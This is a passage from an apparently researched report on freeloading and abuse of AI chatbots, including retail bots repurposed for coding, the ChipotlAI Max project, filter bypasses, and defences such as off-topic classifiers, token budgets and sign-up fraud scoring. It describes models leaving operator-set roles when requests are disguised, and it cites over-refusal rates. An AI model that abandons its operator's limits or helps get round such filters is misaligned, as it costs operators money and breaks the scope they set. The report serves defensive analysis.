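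A confirmation step can stop a hijacked assistant if the user sees the recipients and the full text before anything goes out. Brodt and colleagues say that confirmation reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because people make mistakes. Someone who approves dozens of drafts a day may stop reading them, and an agent running in the background has nobody to ask. Confirmation also doesn't stop deliberate spammers such as AkiraBot's operators, who would approve every message.

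AkiraBot also shows how little a provider can learn from the content of single requests, because each one, read separately, would have looked like a harmless request for a marketing message. The bot appears from its logs to have used OpenAI's service for at least four months. OpenAI said it had disabled "the API key involved" after SentinelOne shared its findings, and that it was still looking for related accounts. It did not say whether it had noticed anything earlier, so the case doesn't prove that its monitoring missed the spam.

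A monitor that compared requests over time might have noticed the same template filled in for thousands of unrelated businesses, but an honest advertising agency could produce the same pattern. AkiraBot differed by bypassing captchas and posting unwanted messages, and it did neither through OpenAI's service. To recognise the abuse, OpenAI needed outside information, such as complaints from website owners or a report like SentinelOne's.

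Zenity's test of Atlas confirmed the 2018 warning that an outsider could turn a commercial assistant into a spambot, but the attackers in these cases used written instructions, not adversarial programs. There is more evidence that assistants can be turned into spies, though most of it also comes from researchers. The large spam campaign that did happen did not require a hijacked assistant, because its operators could ask a language model for the text and send it with their own software.

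## Retail chatbots used as free coding assistants, 2026

On 6 March 2026, an X user advised others to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for free through Amazon's customer support. Later that month, a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda seemed to show Pepper, the chatbot of the US restaurant chain Chipotle, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) covers both posts. It also lists Hooda's company, Docket, among firms that sell tools for testing customer-service bots, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject.

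The evidence about Amazon is fairly solid. In examples circulating by early April 2026, people had asked its shopping bot for code that prints the Fibonacci sequence of numbers, or for a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com, a news site for IT managers, reproduced the behaviour and reported it on 9 April in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* says that Reddit users had worked out in late 2025 that the bot, Rufus, ran on Claude, and claimed to have got past a simple keyword filter. Amazon lists Claude Sonnet among the models behind Rufus, along with its own Nova and a custom model. It renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping on 13 May.

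### Did Chipotle's bot write code?

A Chipotle spokesperson, Sally Evans, told CIO.com that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. Evans did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper used instead or why the company thought the image was fake. The post's apparent author did not reply to CIO.com.

Such stories could plausibly be faked. In April a nearly identical story spread about a McDonald's support bot, and one version drew 1.6 million views. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence that the incident had happened.

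Chipotle's denial conflicts with other accounts. Two weeks earlier, CX Foundation had reported that Chipotle had already stopped its bot, Pepper, from answering irrelevant questions, which would have been unnecessary if the bot could not answer them. Maksim Soltan then worked out how to reach Pepper from outside Chipotle's website, and Rob Dezendorf used this to connect Pepper to OpenCode, a free coding tool, and called the result ChipotlAI Max. According to the project page, quoted by Stephen Downes (2026) in *ChipotlAI-Max*, Pepper could write Python and solve programming puzzles, and was "still live".

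Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, published on 4 June, accepts these claims. It reports that developers had been getting code from Pepper since March, and that after ChipotlAI Max appeared, Chipotle changed its product so that nobody could connect to it that way again. By then 824 people had starred the project on GitHub and dozens had copied it.

Pepper could probably write code, at least by the time of ChipotlAI Max. An order-taking bot with scripted replies would have been useless inside a coding tool, and Chipotle would have had little reason to block the tool's access. The March image could still be fake, even if the real bot could write code. The evidence doesn't include a test of Pepper like the one CIO.com ran on Amazon's bot. Gizmodo describes Pepper's software, IPsoft's Amelia, only as an automated conversation algorithm, so it is unclear whether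 Pepper used a general language model.

### Reprogramming without a program

These cases are the closest everyday match to the theft of computation that Elsayed and colleagues described in 2018. Someone uses a public service as an ordinary visitor and, by changing only the input, gets the model to do useful work that its owner never meant to offer, at the owner's expense. In the 2020 tests on commercial image services, by contrast, the researchers paid the normal price for every query.

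The method is much simpler than in 2018, when the attacker had to train a pattern and translate the labels. Now a visitor to a shop's website only has to type a request in English. The model behind the chatbot could already write code before the shop rented it, and the shop has only told it to stick to shopping. Nik Kale, who works on AI security with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, told CIO.com that such an instruction is "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism".

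Adversarial reprogramming gives a model a new task, whereas a chatbot user gets around a restriction on a task the model can already do. The chatbot user's conduct is easier to carry out but harder to classify. Fast Company and CIO.com both call it prompt injection. That term fits the attempts by Reddit users to defeat a filter, but it fits less well when someone asks for a Fibonacci program and gets one.

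Coding help is also worth more than reading digits, since many people pay for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starts at $20 a month. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that ChipotlAI Max began as a joke and caught on because people want more computing than they can afford.

### What the freeloaders cost

Kale estimates that an ordinary question, such as where an order is, takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short Python program takes more than 2,000. From these figures, Kale calculates that a coding session costs roughly ten times as much as an ordinary one.

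Suppose that a fraction f of all sessions are off-purpose and that each uses m times as many tokens as an ordinary one. If an ordinary session costs one unit, then for every session the operator handles, ordinary use costs 1 − f on average and off-purpose use costs fm. The off-purpose share of the bill is therefore

fm / (1 − f + fm)

With f = 5% and m = 10, this is 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%. If the freeloaders would not otherwise have used the chatbot, they raise the bill by 0.5 / 0.95, or 53%.

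Both inputs are commentators' estimates, not measurements. Kale offered 5% as a hypothetical. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CIO.com that if 5–8% of traffic were off-purpose or highly complex, it could account for a quarter or more of the spending. By the formula, such sessions would have to use about four to six times the usual number of tokens. The multiple could be higher when a coding tool is using the chatbot, because it may send many requests to finish one job. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that agentic tasks use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an equivalent chatbot exchange.

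The table gives the off-purpose share of the bill, in per cent, for a range of assumptions.

| Off-purpose share of sessions | 5 times the tokens | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 23.3 |
| 5% | 20.8 | 34.5 | 61.2 |
| 8% | 30.3 | 46.5 | 72.3 |

The result depends heavily on f, and nobody has published a measured value for a retail chatbot. If one visitor in a thousand asks for code, the cost is negligible even at the highest multiple.

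The multiple of ten may also be too high for a single request. Kale's figures seem to leave out the operator's instructions, which the model processes with every request. If those take 750 tokens, an ordinary session uses about 1,000 tokens and the coding session about 2,750. The multiple drops to 2.75, and 5% of sessions would account for about 13% of the bill. But providers generally charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and a program consists mostly of written tokens, so the true multiple is probably between 2.75 and ten.

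### Why the bill may not reveal it

An operator who looks only at total spending may not notice that people are using its chatbot for coding. Suppose an ordinary session takes 250 tokens, a coding session takes 2,500, and the share of coding sessions rises from 1% to 5% over a year. The average session then grows from 272.5 tokens to 362.5, or about 2.4% a month. Longer conversations or a change in the chatbot's instructions could have the same effect. According to Gogia, most companies record conversations, tokens and total cost, but few can separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of everything else.

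A session that uses many tokens is not necessarily abusive. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion column written in reply to CIO.com, describes a hypothetical customer who has booked a restaurant table for twelve, pastes in the whole party's dietary needs, and asks the chatbot to check every dish on the menu. This could easily use more tokens than writing a short Python program, but it is what the restaurant would want its chatbot to do.

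A sudden attack is easier to see. Vercel, a web hosting company, described one in *Protecting against token theft* (2026). On 12 April, traffic to its public documentation chatbot rose to about ten times the normal level. Roughly nine in ten requests therefore came from the attack, which would have accounted for about 90% of the cost even if its requests were no longer than usual.

Vercel says the chatbot would have cost more than $10,000 a day to run at the attack's peak of 1,300 requests a minute. That works out at just over half a cent per request. The attackers sent hundreds of thousands of requests over two days, and Vercel blocked many of them. At that rate, even a million answered requests would have cost about $5,300, so the actual loss was probably well below $10,000. Vercel also sells the bot-detection service that it credits with stopping the attack.

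### The dispute over whether it matters

Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, doubts that many people will use retail chatbots for coding. They can use ChatGPT for free, and he calls a shop's chatbot "probably the worst tool" for the task. Nader Henein of Gartner thinks the financial damage will be small because most large organisations either pay a flat rate for their models or run them on their own machines.

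Kale says that free chatbots soon cut off anyone with complex questions, while company chatbots are "unmetered" and often run more capable models. "Unmetered" here means that visitors face no usage limit, though the operator may well be paying for every token. The claim is surely true of some company chatbots, but Kale gives no figures on how many.

The choices of people looking for free computing give some support to St-Maurice. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to language models for other software to use. They traced the access to 64 services, of which Pepper was the only restaurant or shop assistant. More than half of the projects used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. The researchers searched for phrases such as "free llm api", so they may have missed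 projects aimed at shops. But the free general chatbots evidently offer enough for many freeloaders despite the limits Kale mentions, and a freeloader can get round a limit by using several accounts.

Interest in the practice is growing. Developers created 93% of the 513 projects in 2026. Resellers of cheap AI access have also begun to use support chatbots, according to Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) and Willison (2026), both of which draw on an investigation by Matt Lenhard. Resellers need far more computing than hobbyists and have an incentive to use every available source. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's threat researchers call coding through support chatbots "low-level resource theft" and contrast it with the much larger bills that criminals run up with stolen keys.

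Henein's point about flat rates holds for the operator's monthly bill, but the provider still has to supply the computing and may raise the price or impose a cap if use keeps growing. A company that runs its own model loses little unless the extra requests make customers wait.

For a large retailer, even a high rate of abuse might be affordable. Amazon said that more than 300 million shoppers used Rufus in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. If 5% of them had each asked for one 2,000-token program, at an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the total would have been $300,000, a trivial amount for Amazon. *This problem might not need a solution* also argues that a company may do better to tolerate a few stray requests for code and concentrate on serving customers well, because every proposed remedy has serious drawbacks.

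That seems right for occasional visitors who type a question into the chat window, but it is poor advice if someone has connected the chatbot to other software, because one connection can send more requests than thousands of customers. St-Maurice, though sceptical about the cost, also regards the coding requests as a possible sign of a bigger problem. A person who finds that a chatbot will write code may then test what else it will do.

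### The legal position

ChipotlAI Max led to speculation that Dezendorf had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The lawyers Gizmodo consulted thought this highly unlikely, because Pepper was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime attorney, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password or broken in, and compared the conduct to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket.

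An earlier analysis, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), was less reassuring. It applied two parts of the act to the 2018 reprogramming attack, using a hypothetical customer of a paid image service.

One part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information from a computer by exceeding one's authorised access. US appeals courts disagreed about what this meant. On the broad reading, breaking a service's terms could be enough, so reprogramming would be a violation. On the narrow reading, a user has to get past a technical barrier, which reprogramming would not do because the attacker only sends queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to prefer the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2021 it did. The ruling supports DeMarco's view of the chatbot cases, but it might not protect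 someone who got past the changes Chipotle made afterwards, since those look more like a barrier.

The other part prohibits knowingly sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer, where damage includes impairing the "integrity or availability" of a system. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought reprogramming would violate this on its face. That seems inconsistent with their view that evasion attacks, which trick a model into a wrong answer, cause no damage, since neither attack changes the model. A chatbot that has just written a Python program can still take food orders. A large volume of requests might count as damage, since a court has applied this provision to mass emails that overwhelmed a recipient's system. The provision would therefore fit an attack like the one on Vercel better than a few requests for code.

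A claim for breach of contract looks more promising. Chipotle's terms forbid users to alter or modify its services except as reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College in New York, told Gizmodo that rerouting the chatbot into a coding tool has nothing to do with customer support. Hou and colleagues found that the terms covering Pepper also prohibit passing the service on to others. Of the 62 services whose terms they could obtain, 58 ban at least one practice that such projects rely on. These clauses would be harder to use against an ordinary visitor who only types a coding question into the chat window, because that neither modifies the service nor passes it on.

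Even a successful claim might recover very little. Lev-Aritz says damages are hard to quantify when a service is open to the public, and doubts that the project meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. At two cents for a 2,000-token answer, 10,000 answers would cost $200. Chipotle would also have to reconcile a claim for the cost of generated code with its earlier statement to a reporter that Pepper could not produce code.

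Lev-Aritz sees the main legal risk in Dezendorf's project page, which invited other developers to do the same with the chatbots of Home Depot, Expedia and other large companies, and included instructions. In Lev-Aritz's view, this is evidence of intent, which could strengthen a case under the anti-hacking law, and each contributor would become part of the scheme. A prosecutor or company would still have to show unauthorised access or damage. But each new target adds another company that might sue to make an example of somebody. Chipotle had not sued by 4 June. Dezendorf had written on the project page that a lawsuit would be "worth it", but told Gizmodo that the practice was "definitely not legal".

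## Telling off-purpose requests from legitimate ones

Suing people who use a chatbot for coding would recover little, so operators mostly have to keep the model to its task by technical means. The cheapest is a written instruction to stay on topic, but Nik Kale, in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, regards such an instruction as only a suggestion. The same model has to interpret the rule and serve the user, and when the two conflict, nothing outside the model decides which takes priority.

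*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict with simulated users. The study gave three models five roles, including a tutor, a financial adviser and a job interviewer, and ran 240 conversations for each pairing. The models broke their instructions most often when the role required them to withhold help that the user asked for, such as the full solution to a homework problem. A shop's chatbot is in the same position when a user asks it for code that the shop has forbidden it to write. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider problem as blurred capability boundaries, since an app built for one purpose can often still do much of what the underlying model can.

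### How often models leave their task

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to an assigned purpose. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each set listed what the assistant could and could not do, gave a stock reply for off-purpose requests, and included rules for resisting manipulation and examples.

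The off-purpose requests were 3,351 factual exam questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. The researchers used each question in its plain form and in a disguised form, rewritten by another model to look as if it belonged to the assistant's field. For the legitimate requests, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 questions per assistant, and three people checked them. The table shows results in English for some of the models, in per cent.

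| Model | Plain off-purpose requests accepted | Disguised ones accepted | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 30.3 | 95.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 0.7 | 71.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 0.1 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 36.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4 | 7.3 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1 | 62.7 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
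| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.1 | 22.0 | 0.1 |

The paper's introduction gives models' miss rates as 12.24% for plain requests and 70.72% for disguised ones. These figures match the averages for only three large open models, and the second is the drop in their refusal rate, in percentage points, when requests are disguised. Those three models accepted 83% of the disguised requests.

The best commercial models did well on all three measures, and newer ones may do better. But a shop is likely to choose a cheaper model to save money, and each of the three cheaper commercial models had a serious weakness. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every undisguised off-purpose question. Lei and colleagues also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question by disguising it further, but they withheld the method.

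Models were more likely to answer an off-purpose request after they had already answered a disguised one. As an HR assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 99.6% of plain off-purpose requests and 68.9% of disguised ones. After it answered one disguised request, it refused only 53.0% of plain requests and 2.8% of disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain requests, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. Ending or resetting a session that has gone off-purpose may therefore work better than relying on the model to refuse the next request.

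Exam questions are a rather artificial test, and results depend on how researchers ask them. Llama 3.1 (8B) refused only 25.5% of the plain questions in OffTopicEval, but in *PVDetector* (2026) an assistant built on the same model refused 99% of questions from MMLU and 84% of ordinary instructions from another collection. The assistants had different instructions, and the one in *PVDetector* also had to start each reply by stating whether it would answer, which may have prompted it to consider its role first. A request for a Python program is more like an ordinary instruction than an exam question, so 84% is probably a better guide than 99% for a shop's assistant.

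In *ScopeBench* (2026), AI agents crossed the boundaries set for their tasks in 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, depending on the model.

### Repairs to the model's instructions

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each user message, in one version telling the model to go back to its instructions before answering. That version raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised requests from 4.2% to 85.4%, while the model still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder raised refusals of disguised requests from 37.3% to 93.8%, but its refusals of legitimate questions also rose, from 3.3% to 43.4%. Mistral improved on every measure in English, but in Hindi its refusals of legitimate questions rose from a third to 81%.

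In the other version, the model was told to restate the request in its shortest form before responding, which tends to remove the disguise. On Flash-Lite, this version refused fewer legitimate questions (18.1%) but also caught fewer disguised requests (70.6%). Both reminders helped GPT-5 about equally, and it still refused fewer than 2% of legitimate questions. An operator can add either reminder in minutes, but has to test it on its own model and in every language its customers use.

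Another repair, activation steering, shifts a model's internal values while it runs. Lei and colleagues scored models with

2AR / (A + R)

where A is the share of legitimate requests accepted and R is the average refusal rate for plain and disguised requests. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Steering raised this score by between 2.6 and 17.1 points in six small tests, but each model needed its own search for the right settings. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar method to models that read both images and text. It produced more refusals of out-of-scope questions than further training did in 41 of 48 settings. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model usually doesn't have.

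### A separate filter

An operator can also use a small classifier to screen messages before they reach the language model. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe one that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has used internally since September 2024. It takes the operator's instructions and the user's message as input and outputs the probability that the message is off-topic. Because the instructions are part of the input, the same classifier can work for a health-policy chatbot and a legal one without retraining. The operator picks a threshold, typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and messages that score above it get a refusal or some guidance.

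A new chatbot has no past conversations on which to train classifiers, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate them. It wrote more than two million pairs of instructions and user messages, half of them off-topic. The researchers used about 17,000 of these pairs for training and validation, and tested the classifiers on 17,201 others. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic messages that the classifier flags.

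| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads both texts together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier that first reads them separately | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions to refuse | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of the two texts, no training | 0.97 | 0.42 |

On a Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, the two classifiers handled 1,919 and 2,216 pairs a minute, or about 0.03 seconds each.

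These scores overstate the method's performance for two reasons. First, half the test messages are off-topic. At that proportion, a precision and recall of 0.99 mean that the filter wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate messages. If only 5% of real messages are off-topic, the same error rates lower precision to about 0.84, so roughly one in six flagged messages is legitimate. Second, the same model wrote the training and test messages. On pairs written by Llama 3.1, recall fell to 0.94 for the first classifier and 0.90 for the second. Chua and colleagues warn that real use may differ from synthetic data, and they left conversations of several turns for later work. Such conversations matter for a shop because whether a message like "now make it shorter" is on topic depends on the messages before it.

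A later test on real customers' questions was much less encouraging. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built a filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. One language model invented off-topic questions, and a second tried to tell them from real customer questions. The researchers used the second model's reasons to improve the next round of invented questions. They then trained a small model on 250 real and 250 invented questions, and tested it on 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic questions from real users.

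The filter was right 76% of the time, slightly less often than if it had labelled every question on-topic (77%). Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each class, was 0.66. These scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others. GPT-5.2, working from instructions written by another model, was right 72% of the time and had a macro F1 of 0.45, which implies that it caught only about two. The sample is small, and a bank's definition of off-topic may be unusually narrow. Even so, the drop in the filter's catch rate from 99% on invented off-topic questions to about 48% on those from real users suggests that the real ones are much harder to recognise.

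Operators that run their own models can look for unusual internal activity instead. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, record the ten most active features in each layer as a model reads a text. They use only legitimate examples to learn which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and they flag texts with unlikely sequences. The method worked much worse for the smaller of their two models on a collection of 150 narrowly defined types of request, where legitimate and out-of-scope requests activate many of the same features.

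### What a filter saves and whom it refuses

Suppose a shop's chatbot has 100,000 sessions a month, of which 5% are off-purpose. A filter that checks each session once catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-purpose | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,400 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

About 30% of the blocked sessions belong to ordinary customers. If an off-purpose session uses 2,500 tokens and the shop pays $10 per million, each one costs 2.5 cents, and the filter saves $112.50 a month. Running the filter costs almost nothing, since GovTech's slower classifier would run 100,000 checks in 52 minutes. That is a saving of about six cents for each customer wrongly refused. If 5% of those customers phoned the shop instead, at $5 a call, the calls would cost $475 a month.

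More generally, the filter pays for itself only if

f × c × s > (1 − f) × a × h

where f is the off-purpose share of sessions, c the catch rate, s the cost of an off-purpose session, a the false-alarm rate, and h the loss from refusing a customer. The filter's own running cost comes on top. The next table applies this to three filters, again with 5% of sessions off-purpose. The first has roughly the error rates that Chua and colleagues found on synthetic messages, and the last those implied by JPMorgan's test.

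| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Off-purpose sessions blocked | Customers refused | Monthly saving | Largest loss per refused customer that the saving covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 4,950 | 950 | $123.75 | 13 cents |
| 90% | 2% | 4,500 | 1,900 | $112.50 | 6 cents |
| 48% | 16% | 2,400 | 15,200 | $60.00 | 0.4 cents |

Probably none of these filters is worth using against people who ask for an occasional short program, which supports the advice in *This problem might not need a solution* to ignore such requests. Checking every message would be worse, because if the 2% false alarms fall at random, a customer who sends five messages has a 9.6% chance of at least one refusal.

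The result changes if off-purpose sessions are expensive. Vercel says a single prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2. If each off-purpose session cost that much, the middle filter would save $9,000 a month, or $4.74 per refused customer. The operator can also lower h by asking refused customers to rephrase or offering them a human agent, which still blocks the coding request.

Using a second language model as the filter is harder to justify. If it has to read 800 tokens of instructions and conversation for each check, 100,000 checks cost $800 at the same price per token, about seven times what the middle filter saves. Gary Longsine, chief executive of Intrinsic Security, told CIO.com that an operator could reduce the cost by running the second model on its own machines, and reduce the delay by running the check while the first model generates its answer. But if the check then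 rejects the request, the operator may already have paid for part of an answer it throws away.

### Budgets that count tokens

An operator can limit how much each session uses without judging what the session is about. The blog post *Lets burn some tokens* recommends a hard limit per session on both input and output tokens. Counting input matters because a chatbot usually has to reread the whole conversation at every turn, so a long session takes more computing than the length of its replies suggests.

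A token budget works best against long coding sessions and software that sends repeated requests. With a limit of 5,000 tokens per session, a visitor could still get two 2,000-token programs, then open a new session and get two more. A limit low enough to stop a single program would also cut off a restaurant customer who pastes in the dietary needs of a party of twelve. Chatbots that carry out tasks need even more tokens. By the Gartner estimate in Thoughtworks' *The token bleed*, an agent processing a return could use 1,250 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 250 for an ordinary exchange.

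Limiting the number of requests is a poor way to control spending, because some requests cost far more than others. Vercel charges about $2 per million ordinary web requests, so a single $2 prompt costs as much as a million of them. A token bucket limits cost directly by giving each customer an allowance of tokens that refills at a steady rate. For example, the allowance might hold up to 20,000 tokens and refill at 1,000 a minute. A customer can then paste in a 15,000-token document at once, and the allowance recovers within 15 minutes. A coding tool that uses 5,000 tokens a minute empties it in five minutes and then has to slow to a fifth of its speed. tianpan.co's *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026) recommends adding a daily cost ceiling for each account, so that a user can't draw on the refill all day.

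Retail chatbots often don't ask visitors to log in, so operators can't always limit use by account. If the operator limits each internet address instead, colleagues who share an office connection also share an allowance, and determined users can evade the limit by spreading their requests across addresses. The attackers who used Vercel's documentation chatbot in April 2026 came through many household internet connections, so limits on each address were ineffective. Account limits are also unreliable. Hou and colleagues found that 304 of the 1,588 routes by which projects reached free models could select or rotate accounts, and they advise providers to watch for coordinated use across accounts.

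Vercel checks whether each request comes from a person or a program, because if it checked only at the start of a session, an attacker could pass once and then send thousands of requests. The check catches a coding tool connected to a shop's chatbot, but not a person who types in a request for code. It might also block a customer whose AI assistant asks about a parcel.

### Splitting the bill by purpose

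Operators can also label each session after it ends, for instance as "delivery", "returns", "product question" or "off-purpose", and add up the tokens under each label. No requests are refused, so mistakes matter less. The totals would show a slow growth in coding sessions that is hard to see in a total bill, though only after the operator has paid for them. The main drawback for honest users is the loss of privacy, because the operator has to analyse their conversations.

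Suppose the shop uses the middle filter only for labelling. It labels 6,400 sessions as off-purpose when the true number is 5,000, an overcount of 28%. An operator that has measured the filter's error rates on a hand-checked sample can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (6.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 5%

This would give a retailer the figure that nobody has yet published, the share of its sessions that are off-purpose.

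The estimate of spending needs less correction. If ordinary sessions use 250 tokens, the flagged sessions account for 11.7 million of the month's 36.3 million tokens, or 32%. This is close to the true share of 34% because the missed coding sessions and the wrongly flagged ordinary ones partly cancel out. If the filter's mistakes were mostly long, complicated customer questions of 2,500 tokens each, the off-purpose share would appear to be about 40%.

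Kale recommends using a session's content and token count together. A session that uses many tokens and appears unrelated to shopping is a better candidate for blocking than one that meets only one of these conditions. This avoids blocking the menu question for the party of twelve, if the filter recognises it as related to shopping, and lets through stray requests that use few tokens.

### Narrower models

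Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advises companies to replace general language models with small ones that cover a specific subject, such as the ingredients in a food company's products. Freeloaders have little reason to use a model that can't write useful code. Leggett says running such a model privately is the most expensive option and may not be worth the money. A small model would also give poorer answers to legitimate questions outside its subject.

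A small model may still answer many off-purpose requests. In OffTopicEval, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 accepted 81% of plain off-purpose requests and 99% of disguised ones, and it refused 18% of legitimate questions. A shop that switched to it would probably pay less for each off-purpose answer and attract fewer people looking for good code, but the model would be worse at staying on topic than larger Qwen-3 models.

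## False sign-ups and networks of accounts

Token budgets, query monitors and bans mostly work account by account, so they restrain only people who can't easily get another. Suppose an account costs *a* dollars to open and provides computing worth *v* dollars before the allowance runs out or the provider closes the account. Someone who opens accounts in bulk gains *v* − *a* on each one, and bans stop this only if *v* falls below *a*.

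Suppose a free trial includes $25 of computing, which a thief can resell for $5. If an account costs $1 to open, the thief makes $4 per trial. If the provider bans the account after a tenth of the allowance is used, the thief gets only 50 cents and loses money. But if an account costs five cents, the thief still makes 45 cents and can open another. A reprogramming attack would use up hundreds of accounts, which is a real obstacle at $1 each but only a nuisance at five cents.

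### Free trials

In May 2026 Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said that token thieves made up one in six new customer sign-ups at AI firms. *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the thieves resell the tokens or use them for their own schemes. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Roberts that free-trial abuse had more than doubled in six months. Subscription Insider reports Stripe's figure as one in six attempted sign-ups at AI services that use Stripe, so it may include many people whom the services turned away.

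Free trials suit ordinary software because one more user costs the seller almost nothing. A trial of an accounting program, for example, adds a few entries to a database. But every request to an AI product runs a large model, for which the firm must rent hardware or pay a provider by the token. An AI trial is also worth more to a thief, because almost any developer can use tokens, while few people want a spare login to an accounting program.

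In Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, a podcast transcript, Sands describes a large AI company that spent $25 on model use for each free trial. Only 4% of trial users went on to pay, so the company spent $625 on trials for each paying customer ($25 / 0.04). Sands says the vast majority of trial users were abusers who never meant to pay. Roberts reports a similar figure, $500 per customer, at one start-up.

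Thieves use software agents to drain a trial within minutes, before the firm's staff can review the account. At $10 per million tokens, a $25 trial covers 2.5 million tokens. A person using 1,000 tokens per exchange would need 2,500 exchanges to use them up. A program running 50 conversations at once, each using 100 tokens a second, would finish in a little over eight minutes. A reviewer checking suspicious accounts the next morning can only confirm the loss, so the firm has to run automatic checks at sign-up or release the allowance gradually.

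Thieves can also exploit monthly billing. Sands says some customers use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, sometimes within an hour, and never pay the bill. Roberts describes payment systems in development that would charge customers continuously, in digital currency, as they use a service. These systems would limit unpaid bills but wouldn't protect trials, which are free. Some firms have stopped offering trials and win fewer customers as a result.

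### Scoring a sign-up

Stripe sells a fraud detector called Radar, which used to assess people only when they paid. AI firms now also run it when someone opens an account. The firm sends Radar the account details, receives a risk score, and decides whether to grant a trial. Roberts says the inputs include the network address, the email domain and the device fingerprint. A device fingerprint combines details such as browser version, screen size and installed fonts, which together may identify a machine even if its owner keeps changing email addresses.

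Each input is a weak clue. The email domain may provide throwaway mailboxes, or someone may have already started several trials on the same device. Lin and Wang explain in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Radar also draws on the payment card's history across all the businesses that use Stripe. If someone has used a card for ten trials elsewhere and every later charge failed, an eleventh firm can refuse the trial even if it has no record of that card. The leading digits of the card number help Radar recognise virtual cards, which a cardholder can create for one purchase and then cancel.

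Roberts reports that one Stripe client raised its conversion rate, the share of potential customers who go on to pay, from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 by blocking fraudulent accounts. A firm can raise this rate without winning more customers. If 100 people start trials and four of them pay, refusing 88 who would never have paid leaves four payers among 12 trials. At $25 per trial, the cost of winning each customer falls from $625 to $75. If the firm instead refuses 91 people, one of whom would have paid, three payers remain among nine trials and the rate is again 1 in 3. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the firm turned away good customers.

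The client can't have been typical either. If one in six of its trials had been abusive, removing them would have raised the rate from 4% to only 4.8%. To reach 33% with the same number of paying customers, it must have stopped nearly nine trials in ten.

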